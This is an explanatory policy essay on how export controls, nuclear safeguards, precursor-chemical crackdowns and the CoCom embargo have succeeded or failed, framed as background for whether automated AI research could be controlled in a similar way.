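# When controls on enabling technologies have worked, and whether automated AI research could be controlled the same way

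## What an enabling technology is and when a control on one has worked

An enabling technology is one that governments control mainly for the hazards it helps people create, rather than for any harm it does itself. A standard example is the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates the isotopes of uranium. The machine itself injures nobody, but a country with enough of them can make either fuel for power stations or the core of a bomb. Governments have treated certain chemicals, machine tools, rocket parts and powerful computers in much the same way. Since the 1940s they have refused to sell such goods, sold them with conditions, or only told one another what they were selling, with very uneven results. This record is relevant to automated artificial intelligence (AI) research, in which AI systems do the work of developing better AI systems. Controlling such research for what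 it may lead to would mean treating it as an enabling technology, so anyone who proposes this needs to know why the older controls worked or failed.

A weapon differs from an enabling technology because its purpose is harm. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, puts missiles and bullets in a class of "munition technologies" for this reason. At the opposite extreme is electricity, a general-purpose technology that goes into nearly every product and trade, including weapons. A government could hardly withhold it for security reasons without stopping ordinary life. Horowitz calls electricity an enabling technology, and AI "the ultimate enabler", because he uses the phrase for anything with broad applications across other technologies. Export controllers need a narrower definition, limited to technologies that lead to a particular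 hazard. Still, if AI as a whole resembles electricity more than the centrifuge, as his comparison suggests, a government that wants to control AI research has to find some part of AI that it can treat separately.

Rockets are a borderline case. A rocket that lifts a satellite into orbit can, with changes, carry a warhead to another continent, so its engine is close to being a weapon part and is also the basis of a civilian industry. In 1993 India tried to buy rocket engines and satellite-launch technology from Russia. *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (Gallagher, Rand and colleagues, 2023), a history of American controls by researchers at the University of Maryland, reports that the United States threatened Russian defence firms with sanctions because the technology could also improve Indian missiles. Russia dropped the formal transfer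 of technology, but accused Washington of wanting to keep competitors out of the launch business. Officials call goods of this sort dual-use. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* describes two ways of defining the term, either by the characteristics of the technology itself, as nuclear specialists tend to do, or by the context and the people using it. The engine was a potential missile part wherever it went under the first definition, while under the second its status depended largely on whether one trusted the buyer.

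Most current AI uses machine learning, which the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, describes as computers performing tasks without explicit instructions, often by generalising from patterns in data. The product is a model, a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a long file of numbers that the developer's computers adjust repeatedly during training, as the model works through data. Running the finished model is called inference, and anyone with the weights and enough computers can do it. Training and inference both use compute, the processing done by AI chips, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time, and an open-weight model is one whose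 weights anyone may download. Vermeer's (2024) report for the American research institute RAND, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, lists model weights, code and user interfaces as the end products of AI development. The end products of a nuclear weapons programme are physical objects or events, which others can track.

### Refusing, licensing and reporting

A control is any rule, made by one state or several, that denies, licenses, limits or monitors a technology. The bluntest kind is denial, or refusing to supply the technology. Gallagher and colleagues distinguish three forms of denial by who refuses. In the first, one state tries to keep a technology from everyone else, as the United States did under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which shut out even Britain and Canada, its partners in building the bomb. American leaders wrongly believed that they could control the world's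 uranium supply and that Soviet engineers were too backward to catch up soon. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952. In the second, a bloc trades freely among its members but refuses its rivals, as in the Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc. In the third, supplier countries agree across political lines to withhold a technology from any buyer they distrust, including their own allies. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in 1974, on that basis.

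Managed access means supplying a technology under licence and then monitoring how it is used. In 1954, after the United States had lost its nuclear monopoly, Congress allowed officials to share reactor technology with foreign countries that accepted limits on its use and safeguards, the accounting and inspection that check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. A year later, the National Security Council explained that helping to build other countries' reactors would give the United States insight into their nuclear activities and some leverage over their policies. The supplier gives up some control over who has the technology in return for knowing what they do with it. Gallagher and colleagues use a broader term, cooperative management, for arrangements in which suppliers and recipients agree on the rules. They judge these arrangements weaker than many officials wanted, but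 more stable and more successful than denial.

The lightest kind of control is transparency, in which states only report. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded the Cold War embargo, tell one another which licences they have granted and refused for exports to non-members. If one member approves a sale "essentially identical" to one that another has refused, the others ask it to say so, but they cannot veto the sale. Reporting is also the only routine check on the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the convention has no formal inspection process, and that the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under it until defectors exposed the work. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, can visit member states and search for banned production.

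In practice, controls mix the three kinds. Export licensing works as managed access if officials usually grant licences and as denial if they usually refuse them. In 1997 the US Commerce Department began to publish its Entity List, which names particular firms and institutes abroad that face stricter licensing than the rest of their country. Officials could then refuse a suspect laboratory without cutting off other buyers in the same country.

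### Four grades of success

Few controls have worked if working means that the buyer never obtains the technology. Gallagher and colleagues conclude that, since the Cold War, denial of technologies related to weapons of mass destruction has "slowed but rarely stopped" determined buyers. Their fullest example is India's missile programme. In the early 1980s Indian planners expected foreign suppliers to cut them off and began making the parts at home. The main suppliers agreed on limits in 1987, in the Missile Technology Control Regime. Gallagher and colleagues cite political scientist Dinshaw Mistry's estimate that developing key components at home took India five years longer and cost 10% more than buying them abroad would have. India still tested a short-range missile in 1988, and by April 1999 it had tested one that could carry a nuclear warhead 2,000 kilometres.

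Vermeer finds a similar pattern in encryption. He judges that American export restrictions very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption software, but motivated users still got it, and they may have been the people who most worried the security agencies.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the Maryland finding. It comes from a historical review of American policy rather than a count of cases, so "rarely" isn't based on a number. It also covers only "determined" governments, and a government that gives up after a refusal no longer looks determined, so the finding leaves it out.

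It is more useful to judge a control's success by degree than as all or nothing. The best result is prevention, where the buyer never gets the capability. Delay is the next best, and its value depends on how the controller uses the time. Gallagher and colleagues use this test to judge whether a control that only delays was worthwhile. A control may also raise the price of the capability. A 10% increase will not deter a government that has decided to have missiles, but a large enough increase might make the same project unaffordable for a poor state or a terrorist group.

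The last grade, detection in time to respond, is easier to meet, because the control need not obstruct the buyer as long as someone notices early enough to act. In 2002 an opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work, as Wasil and colleagues recount. International inspectors then confirmed violations, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme. The first warning came from outside the inspection system, but that system was in place to follow it up. The Soviet biological weapons programme doesn't count as a case of timely detection, because it was exposed only after it had produced weapons.

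However a control is graded, its effect is hard to prove because nobody sees what would have happened without it. President Kennedy warned in the 1960s that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten states have ever acquired them, and one of those, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal. Vermeer lists this among the unequivocal successes of nuclear governance. But the gap between forecast and outcome measures the effect of controls only if Kennedy was right about a world without them, and he may have overestimated how many governments wanted the bomb. Some may have held back because an ally protected them or because they had better uses for the money.

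The evidence is also skewed toward failures. A missile flight or a nuclear test can be observed, while a government that considered the difficulties and dropped the idea may leave only a memorandum in a closed archive. Controls also seldom act alone. In the years when suppliers were restricting missile parts, the United States and Russia destroyed more than 5,000 of their own missiles under arms treaties. Gallagher and colleagues think such steps help to explain why several countries with short- and medium-range missiles did not build many of them or develop longer-range ones. No one knows how much of this restraint was due to the export controls.

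Not knowing what would have happened without a control also makes it hard to tell whether the control did harm. The United States tightened its rules on satellite exports at the end of the 1990s, and by 2006 the American share of the commercial market had fallen from 80% to 50%. China bought satellites elsewhere, launched its own communications satellite in 2008, and began selling to other customers whom the American rules had put off. Gallagher and colleagues argue that the rules helped create a competitor. They may well be right, although China might have built the satellite anyway.

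Estimates such as Mistry's are therefore about the best evidence available. He names his comparison (buying the same parts from abroad), so others can dispute it. He also estimates that Chinese and North Korean help saved Pakistan a few years in developing its missiles. The two estimates are consistent, but both are one scholar's judgement of how fast engineers would have worked under other conditions.

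### Five features that help a controller

Because the results of a control are hard to judge afterwards, analysts also ask beforehand whether a technology can be controlled. Gallagher and colleagues consider seven factors, including whether the technology is hardware or software and how far it has already spread. Vermeer compares four technologies on their security risks, dual uses, barriers to entry, and whether there are physical assets to control. Of the four, only nuclear technology combines lasting high barriers with controllable physical assets; encryption has neither. These lists overlap a good deal, and five features account for most of what has helped controllers in practice.

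A physical chokepoint is an input or step that every route to the hazard requires and that someone can withhold or monitor. Controlling it allows the rest of the technology, including textbooks and trained people, to be left unrestricted. Gallagher and colleagues expect that attempts to deny access to a technology will fail if it is almost entirely software.

Few suppliers means that only a handful of firms or governments can provide the item, so a small group can close the market by agreement. When there are many suppliers, a buyer refused by one country can get a comparable item from another, a condition called foreign availability.

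A detectable signature is a physical or recorded trace that lets outsiders tell an activity is going on, such as an unusual building, particles in the dust, or a series of odd purchases. It gives warning of cheating. It also makes promises more reliable, because a state that can check on its rivals has less reason to break the rules first.

When a technology has modest civilian value, ordinary industry and consumers lose little if it is scarce, so political opposition to a control stays weak enough for governments to keep it in place. Large commercial markets attract private money for research, as well as companies with a reason to fight or evade the rules.

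Slow spread means the capability passes only gradually from its first holders to others, a process scholars call diffusion. This gives the controller time to notice the hazard, negotiate and write rules before the technology has advanced or spread much further. Gallagher and colleagues warn that by the time governments agree on a control, technical advances and diffusion have often made it out of date.

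The five features matter for different grades of success. Chokepoints and a small number of suppliers help most with prevention and delay, while detection depends on a signature. Civilian value and the speed of spread mostly determine how long a control lasts. The features also affect one another. A profitable civilian market attracts new suppliers, who speed up the spread, and several countries may control a chokepoint that only one held ten years earlier.

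## Fissile material as a physical chokepoint

Nuclear weapons are the usual example of a hazard with a physical chokepoint. A state that wants a bomb must first obtain plutonium or highly enriched uranium, known together as fissile material. For decades this required large, expensive plants that were hard to hide. Governments have therefore concentrated their controls on the material and the equipment that produces it.

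A nuclear explosion is a chain reaction in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. Few materials can sustain one fast enough to explode. Natural uranium can't, because less than 1% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily, so a bomb-maker has to raise that share by enrichment. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3% to 5%, while weapon designers want about 90%. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside reactors, and a bomb-maker must then extract it from the highly radioactive used fuel, a step called reprocessing. Even a hydrogen bomb needs fissile material, because a smaller fission explosion sets it off.

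The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, keeps a slightly longer list. Its current safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) also includes uranium-233, which reactors can make from thorium, among the materials fit for direct use in a weapon. Controls on these materials would be much less effective if there were an unmonitored substitute. In 1999 the IAEA's board considered two rarer elements, neptunium and americium. It judged that neptunium posed a considerably lower risk than uranium or plutonium and that americium posed practically none, but the agency still wrote to 39 states to ask about their stocks.

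Early uranium enrichment plants were enormous. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes the nuclear scientist R. Scott Kemp as saying that early enrichment used nearly three times as much electricity as the industrial city of Detroit. Producing plutonium requires a reactor and a heavily shielded reprocessing plant. Either way, a government has to commit money, land and skilled staff for years, and satellites can usually see the construction.

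Designing a bomb has been easier than getting the fissile material for it. In the mid-1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design one from public sources, and within about three years they had a design that the laboratory found credible. A warhead small enough for a missile is harder to design, but no design is useful without the material. The IAEA takes a similar view when it plans inspections. It estimates how long a state would need to turn diverted material into bomb components, assuming the state has already built and tested the rest of the weapon.

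### How safeguards work

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, commits nearly every state without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. In return, these states may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes under IAEA safeguards. The standard safeguards agreement covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, including any the state has not declared.

A state first declares the amounts and locations of its nuclear material. It also gives the agency the layout of each nuclear plant so that inspectors can decide where to measure and what to watch. It must report a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. The full procedures apply only once uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched, so they don't cover mines and ore mills.

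Inspectors then check the declaration by material accounting, which resembles a financial audit. The operator records what enters the plant, what leaves and what remains, and inspectors count items, weigh them and take samples to check the records. This is fairly simple at a reactor, where the fuel comes in solid assemblies. An enrichment or reprocessing plant handles gases, liquids and powders, and since every measurement has some error, the records never match the measurements exactly. The difference is called material unaccounted for. Someone diverting material could try to keep the loss within this difference by removing a little at a time.

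Inspectors can't count everything again on every visit, so they put seals on containers and leave cameras running while they are away. If the seals are intact and the recording has no gaps, the last count is still valid. Inspectors call this continuity of knowledge. The seals and cameras also make some obvious forms of cheating harder, such as replacing fuel with dummies or borrowing material from another site during an inspection.

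Inspectors use environmental sampling to look for activities that a state did not declare. They wipe surfaces with a cloth, and laboratories search the dust for particles of uranium or plutonium, which are very difficult to clean away completely. A particle's composition can show that somebody enriched uranium at a place where the state reported no enrichment.

On-site inspection combines these methods. Under an ordinary agreement, inspectors mostly visit declared plants. States that have also accepted the Additional Protocol report more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors into more places. Finding a secret plant still depends heavily on luck and outside intelligence. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that national intelligence agencies, which have satellites and human sources, volunteer tips to the IAEA. The IAEA combines these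 tips with its own more limited information to identify suspect sites.

To decide how much checking is enough, the agency uses the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material with which it cannot rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is a planning figure for inspectors, and a state with slightly less isn't necessarily harmless. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* corrects the frequent description of it as the minimum needed for a bomb. The time allowed for detecting a diversion depends on how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon. The agency's traditional timeliness goals are one month for fresh fissile material, three months for fissile material in used fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

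| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to turn it into weapon parts | Traditional detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in other forms | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in other forms | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | Three months |
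| Low-enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

A licence alone would not be enough for an enrichment plant, because the same machines can enrich uranium for fuel or for bombs. By the usual rules of thumb, a year's fuel for one large power reactor takes at least 100,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, and one significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium takes about 5,000. A plant that supplies a single reactor therefore does enough work in a year for about twenty significant quantities, or one every two and a half weeks. Its operators would need time to adapt the plant, which makes the danger less immediate, but a state with a stock of reactor-grade uranium has already done most of the work of reaching weapon grade. A regulator who approved the plant and then left would learn very little about what it made next, so inspections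 have to continue. Governments accept this intrusion more easily because few industries outside nuclear power need enrichment.

### The record

Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than President Kennedy feared, and almost every state belongs to the NPT. In his commentary *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, counts only nine members known or suspected to have carried on secret nuclear work after joining. He writes that all but two gave up the work, or were persuaded to, well before they had a weapon. The exceptions are Iraq and Syria, where military force ended the programmes. North Korea is hard to fit into this count, because it broke the treaty's rules while a member and went on to build a bomb.

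Baker also rates inspection fairly favourably. The strongest system in wide use, an ordinary safeguards agreement with the Additional Protocol, had no known major failure by 2023, although only a few states are known to have committed a serious violation under it. The older, weaker system repeatedly missed undeclared plants, but Baker finds that those programmes were also exposed or abandoned before they produced a weapon. Both findings cover only known programmes, so any that stayed secret would be missing from them.

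Some nuclear-armed states got their fissile material with help from governments that didn't want more countries to have the bomb. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group's guidelines, public since 1978, include a "trigger list" of nuclear materials, reactors and specially designed equipment. A member that exports anything on the list should require the buyer to accept IAEA safeguards. A second list covers dual-use goods that could contribute significantly to making a bomb. NPT members had already begun work on their own trigger list in 1971, in the Zangger Committee.

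India also shows how much depends on which sites an agreement covers. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports the IAEA's conclusion that safeguarded items in India, Israel and Pakistan had remained in peaceful use. All three countries are outside the NPT, and their agreements apply only to listed items. Their bomb programmes use other plants, which inspectors have no right to visit, so the conclusion gives no information about their arsenals even if it is correct.

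Iraq exposed a similar gap inside the treaty. In the 1980s inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material while Iraq ran a large secret enrichment programme, partly at the same research centre. The inspectors learned the programme's extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Baker writes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections and that the shock led governments to strengthen the rules considerably. In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct, which led to the Additional Protocol of 1997.

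The Khan network bypassed the exporting governments. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a contractor to the European enrichment company Urenco, took centrifuge designs and lists of suppliers back to Pakistan, which used them to enrich uranium for its own bomb. From the late 1980s Khan and his associates sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea, using workshops and middlemen in several countries, some of which had weak export laws. They also sold Libya a bomb design. The network had been trading for well over a decade when Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya in October 2003. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme two months later.

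In North Korea, governments had more trouble responding to violations than detecting them. The country joined the NPT in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors found that samples of its declared plutonium didn't match its account. A 1994 deal froze the plutonium programme, but it collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly pursuing enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006, fourteen years after inspectors found the mismatch. As Wasil and colleagues point out, the IAEA has no power to act on what it finds and can only report to its member states and the Security Council. Those governments never found a response that North Korea would accept and that would also keep it from getting a bomb.

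### Iran in late 2026

Iran has put more strain on the safeguards system than any other current member of the treaty. The United States left the 2015 agreement in 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran kept to the limits at first, then began to exceed them. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% before June 2025. The agreement allowed enrichment only to 3.67%. That stock contained roughly 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or about ten significant quantities. The IAEA knew the amount because its inspectors were in Iranian nuclear plants almost every day.

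Inspectors lost track of the uranium when Israel and the United States bombed the plants in June 2025. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants then known to be operating (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*), but Iran has not said what happened to the uranium. By November 2026 it had still not let inspectors return to the bombed sites, and the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. There may also be a plant that no inspector has seen. Iran declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the agency planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether the plant contains nuclear material.

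The IAEA therefore says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some declared material, which is a weaker statement than accusing Iran of diversion. In October 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said he saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged plants, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). But the traditional goal is to detect diversion of fresh highly enriched uranium within a month, and the agency has lacked continuity of knowledge for about a year and a half.

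Environmental sampling has had some success. In September 2026 the agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, because Iran had failed to cooperate with a long investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). The prospects for a response look poor. A second war began in February 2026, and Iran refuses to admit inspectors to the damaged plants until the war ends for good and the United States meets other Iranian demands. Tehran also says that the Security Council resolution behind the 2015 agreement has expired (Tehran Times, *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*, 2026). Its parliament has offered to pass a law on leaving the NPT quickly if the leadership decides to do so (Kommersant, *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти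 из ДНЯО*, 2026).

The war has also weakened the incentive to accept nuclear inspections. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* notes that military action twice followed IAEA findings, and that Iran accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover. The timing doesn't prove that the findings caused the attacks, but a government that expects an inspection report to lead to an air raid has a strong reason to keep inspectors out, even if it has nothing to hide.

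### Kemp's argument about centrifuges

Kemp, a former US State Department adviser who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had already argued that governments relied too much on withholding technology. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) bases this argument on the gas centrifuge. Earlier enrichment methods needed a huge plant, but Kemp argues that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that exporters can control. In the passage that Milan reproduces, Kemp says a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator, and cost perhaps as little as $20 million in 2014.

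Kemp examined centrifuge development in twenty countries, reviewed earlier secret studies by the American and British governments, and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen programmes. Jenkins, who largely agrees with him, reports that 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment plants did so without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on the article, says that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with very modest technical and human resources. On either count, more than half the programmes could have gone ahead without an exporter's consent. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary engineering caught up with a centrifuge design that changed little.

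A state still needs fissile material to make a bomb, and Kemp does not claim otherwise. But suppliers can no longer block access to it, and a small centrifuge plant is so hard to detect that outsiders may not be able to monitor production either. Any control built on the nuclear model faces the same risk, because an input can remain indispensable after the controller has lost the ability to restrict it.

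If the means are so widely available, something else must explain why so few states have the bomb, and Kemp argues that it is politics. Countries such as Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but did not go on to build weapons, and he says most states with the capability have done the same. For many, building a bomb would put close economic and security ties with the United States at risk, and some see restraint as part of being a respectable member of the international community. He therefore wants governments to pay more attention to the threats and hopes of prestige that make leaders want a bomb. He worries most about states with few such ties, like North Korea, or with powerful enemies, like Iran.

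Defenders of supply controls can answer that the controls were never meant to last forever. According to Jenkins, Kemp accepts that controls can keep a state from building high-performance centrifuges, and that they make a centrifuge programme harder because the state has to develop the machines itself and then spend time finding out why they fail. Gallagher and colleagues found the same pattern of delay in their history of American controls. Delay can be valuable when the remedy is political, because sanctions and negotiations take years to work and governments change in the meantime. Suspicious purchases can also alert intelligence agencies to a programme that satellites would not have detected.

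The choice of cases also matters. States that build centrifuges without ever wanting a bomb show that the machine is feasible, but most of them are not the states the controls are meant to stop. Pakistan, Iran, Libya and North Korea all wanted enrichment, and all used designs that came from Khan. It is odd that these four relied on stolen or smuggled designs if any developing country could easily have produced its own. Kemp could fairly reply that buying was quicker, and that a state with no seller would have succeeded eventually. But that would still mean a delay, and the two sides would then disagree mainly about its length.

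Libya is the best case for the controls. It bought parts for years but never got a working enrichment plant of any size. Kemp attributes this to the state's weak institutions, since a centrifuge programme needs people who can run research and development, though he allows that technology barriers can make such weaknesses worse. On that view, supply controls are most effective against badly organised governments, which he expects to be a small minority of those that try to build a bomb. A capable state that has decided to build one will usually get the fissile material, and the controls then mainly give other governments time to find out and change its mind.

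## Few suppliers and the problem of foreign availability

A controller can close a market more easily when the item has few suppliers. One of the clearest measurements of how much this helps comes from the illegal drug trade.

Methamphetamine is a synthetic stimulant made from a precursor chemical, usually ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also ingredients in cold and allergy medicines. A change in American law had allowed the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to revoke a chemical distributor's registration without proving criminal intent. In May 1995 the agency shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the precursors used to make methamphetamine in the country. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, used the shutdown as a natural experiment, an event researchers don't arrange that changes one thing abruptly enough for them to compare conditions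 before and after.

Before May 1995, the price and purity of methamphetamine in California had been stable and use had been rising steadily, so a sudden break in those trends would probably be due to the shutdown. The economists looked for a break in price, purity, admissions to hospitals and treatment programmes, and arrests. *The War on Drugs* (2009), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, remarked that they made their case almost entirely by laying out the data, with little theory or statistical modelling.

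| Measure | Change after the shutdown | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Roughly tripled, from $30 to $100 a gram in California | Back to its original level within four months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Close to its earlier level within eighteen months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Close to their earlier level within eighteen months |
| Admissions for drug treatment | Fell 35% | Close to their earlier level within eighteen months |
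| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Close to their earlier level within eighteen months |

Methamphetamine use among people arrested also fell by 55%, although there was no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. A comparison over time can't rule out some other change in the same month, but that change would have to explain all of these shifts. Judging the recovery by price alone would have made it look much faster than it was.

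Dobkin and Nicosia call this "quite possibly the DEA's greatest success" against the supply of a major illegal drug. They credit the highly concentrated market for the precursors, and doubt that the agency could do the same to cocaine or heroin, which come from less centralised sources. Even so, the shortage was over within a year and a half. Later restrictions had similar trouble with sellers they didn't cover. After the United States tightened its rules on pseudoephedrine, traffickers diverted huge amounts from Canada, much of it to large laboratories in California. When individual states restricted sales of the precursors, the number of laboratories in a state fell by 36%, but consumption didn't measurably change, probably because users bought methamphetamine made elsewhere.

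Action against a supplier can have more lasting effects. In the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, the economist Soliman says that when the DEA acted against a single doctor who was prescribing opioids improperly, the supply of prescription opioids in the county fell by about 10%, and the decline grew over time. Soliman thinks the crackdowns may have disrupted whole supply networks. Both markets were concentrated, so the number of suppliers can't explain the difference by itself, and how easily a lost supplier can be replaced also matters.

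### The legal test

These substitute sellers are the drug trade's version of foreign availability. American export regulations define that term exactly, because exporters can use it to challenge a control. Under the government's online copy of the rules, eCFR's *Title 15*, an item must meet several conditions at once to qualify.

The target must actually be able to obtain the item, either by making it at home or by buying it from a third country, and the source must be outside American jurisdiction. The foreign item must be of comparable quality, meaning it has the characteristics named in the American control list and resembles the American item in function, technical approach, performance, ease of maintenance and service life. There must also be enough of it to make the American control ineffective. For a country that the United States treats as a military concern, this means enough to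 meet its military needs, so that American exports would add little to its military potential.

Suppose an American firm wants to sell precision machine tools to a navy that needs forty of them. A foreign company offers an equally accurate tool but can build only three a year. That quantity isn't sufficient, so an American refusal would still hold the navy back. If the foreign company could build forty tools of much lower accuracy, it would meet the quantity condition but not the quality condition.

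An exporter who has lost a licence can submit evidence of foreign availability, meaning that foreign sellers can supply the item, to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export licensing. The bureau consults other departments, including Defense and State, and the Secretary of Commerce decides. A successful exporter may get a licence, but only for the items, countries and quantities in the claim. A broader review can end the licence requirement altogether. The president may keep the control anyway if removing it would harm national security, but must then negotiate with the foreign sellers' governments to try to stop the sales.

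Few exporters seem to use this procedure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request*, an undated notice on the paperwork involved, estimates two respondents, who would each need an average of 255 hours. Foreign availability may matter more often than this low use suggests, because a firm may decide that a licence for one sale isn't worth 255 hours of gathering evidence about its competitors. Officials have also not kept the rules up to date. In June 2026 the list of "controlled countries" still included Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which joined NATO in 2004.

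The test exists because a unilateral control, one that a single country imposes, can cost the seller far more than the buyer. Suppose an American company could sell a machine for $100 million, at a profit of $20 million, and a foreign rival offers an equivalent machine for $105 million. If the US government refuses the export licence, the buyer pays $5 million more, the American company loses its $20 million profit, and the rival has new revenue to spend on improving its product. The buyer loses the difference between its best and second-best offers. A control has a real effect when the second-best machine is poor or there is no second offer, because the buyer's loss can then be very large.

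### CoCom

During the Cold War the United States tried to solve this problem by bringing the other sellers into a common embargo. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) operated from 1949 to 1994. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. They never signed a treaty, because some governments didn't want to draw attention to their trade discrimination against the Soviet bloc.

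Officials from the member countries met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of goods that their firms should not sell to the Soviet Union and its allies. The lists included computers, software, telecommunications equipment and metalworking machinery. A member could ask for an exception if it could show that an item had lost its military significance or was unlikely to have a military use.

In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a comparison of CoCom with American controls on China, Lind and Mastanduno judge that CoCom's embargo worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when members had agreed to control only a narrow set of militarily important goods. Discipline weakened in the 1970s as relations with Moscow improved. Requests for exceptions rose into the thousands each year. As the United States asked for more, other members did the same, and some ignored the rules. The Nixon administration let an American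 company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped it improve the guidance of its ballistic missiles.

The best-known violation came to light in 1987, when American intelligence analysts found that Soviet submarines had unusually advanced propellers. These were quieter than earlier ones, which made the submarines harder for NATO to track. Investigators discovered that the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian state-owned firm Kongsberg Våpenfabrik had sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make the propellers.

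Toshiba had earlier refused to sell, but it reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment in violation of the rules. France later said that its machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom "did not work very well" anyway. Once one member sold, another member's refusal no longer kept the machines from the Soviet Union, and the firm that refused lost the business. Even an embargo with few suppliers therefore has a foreign availability problem if each supplier suspects the others of cheating.

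The Soviet government also took much Western technology without the sellers' consent. In 1963 the KGB, the Soviet security service, set up a directorate to acquire it, and by the early 1980s about a thousand of its officers were doing this work around the world. In 1982 the deputy director of the CIA said that Soviet intelligence operations had obtained some 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. Some of these operations collected technology openly rather than stealing it, so the figure includes more than smuggling.

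Estimates of how far CoCom slowed the Soviet Union are rough. Maurice Mountain, who directed the US Defense Department's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about 2–5 years. The department later calculated, partly from documents supplied by a Soviet defector, that Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years by the mid-1980s. These figures are hard to reconcile, unless Mountain meant only the part of the lead that the controls had added, or included a broader range of electronics. Both estimates come from the department that wanted stricter controls. The economist Philip Hanson, whose study of Soviet technology imports Lind and Mastanduno consider authoritative, concludes more cautiously that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military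 capabilities.

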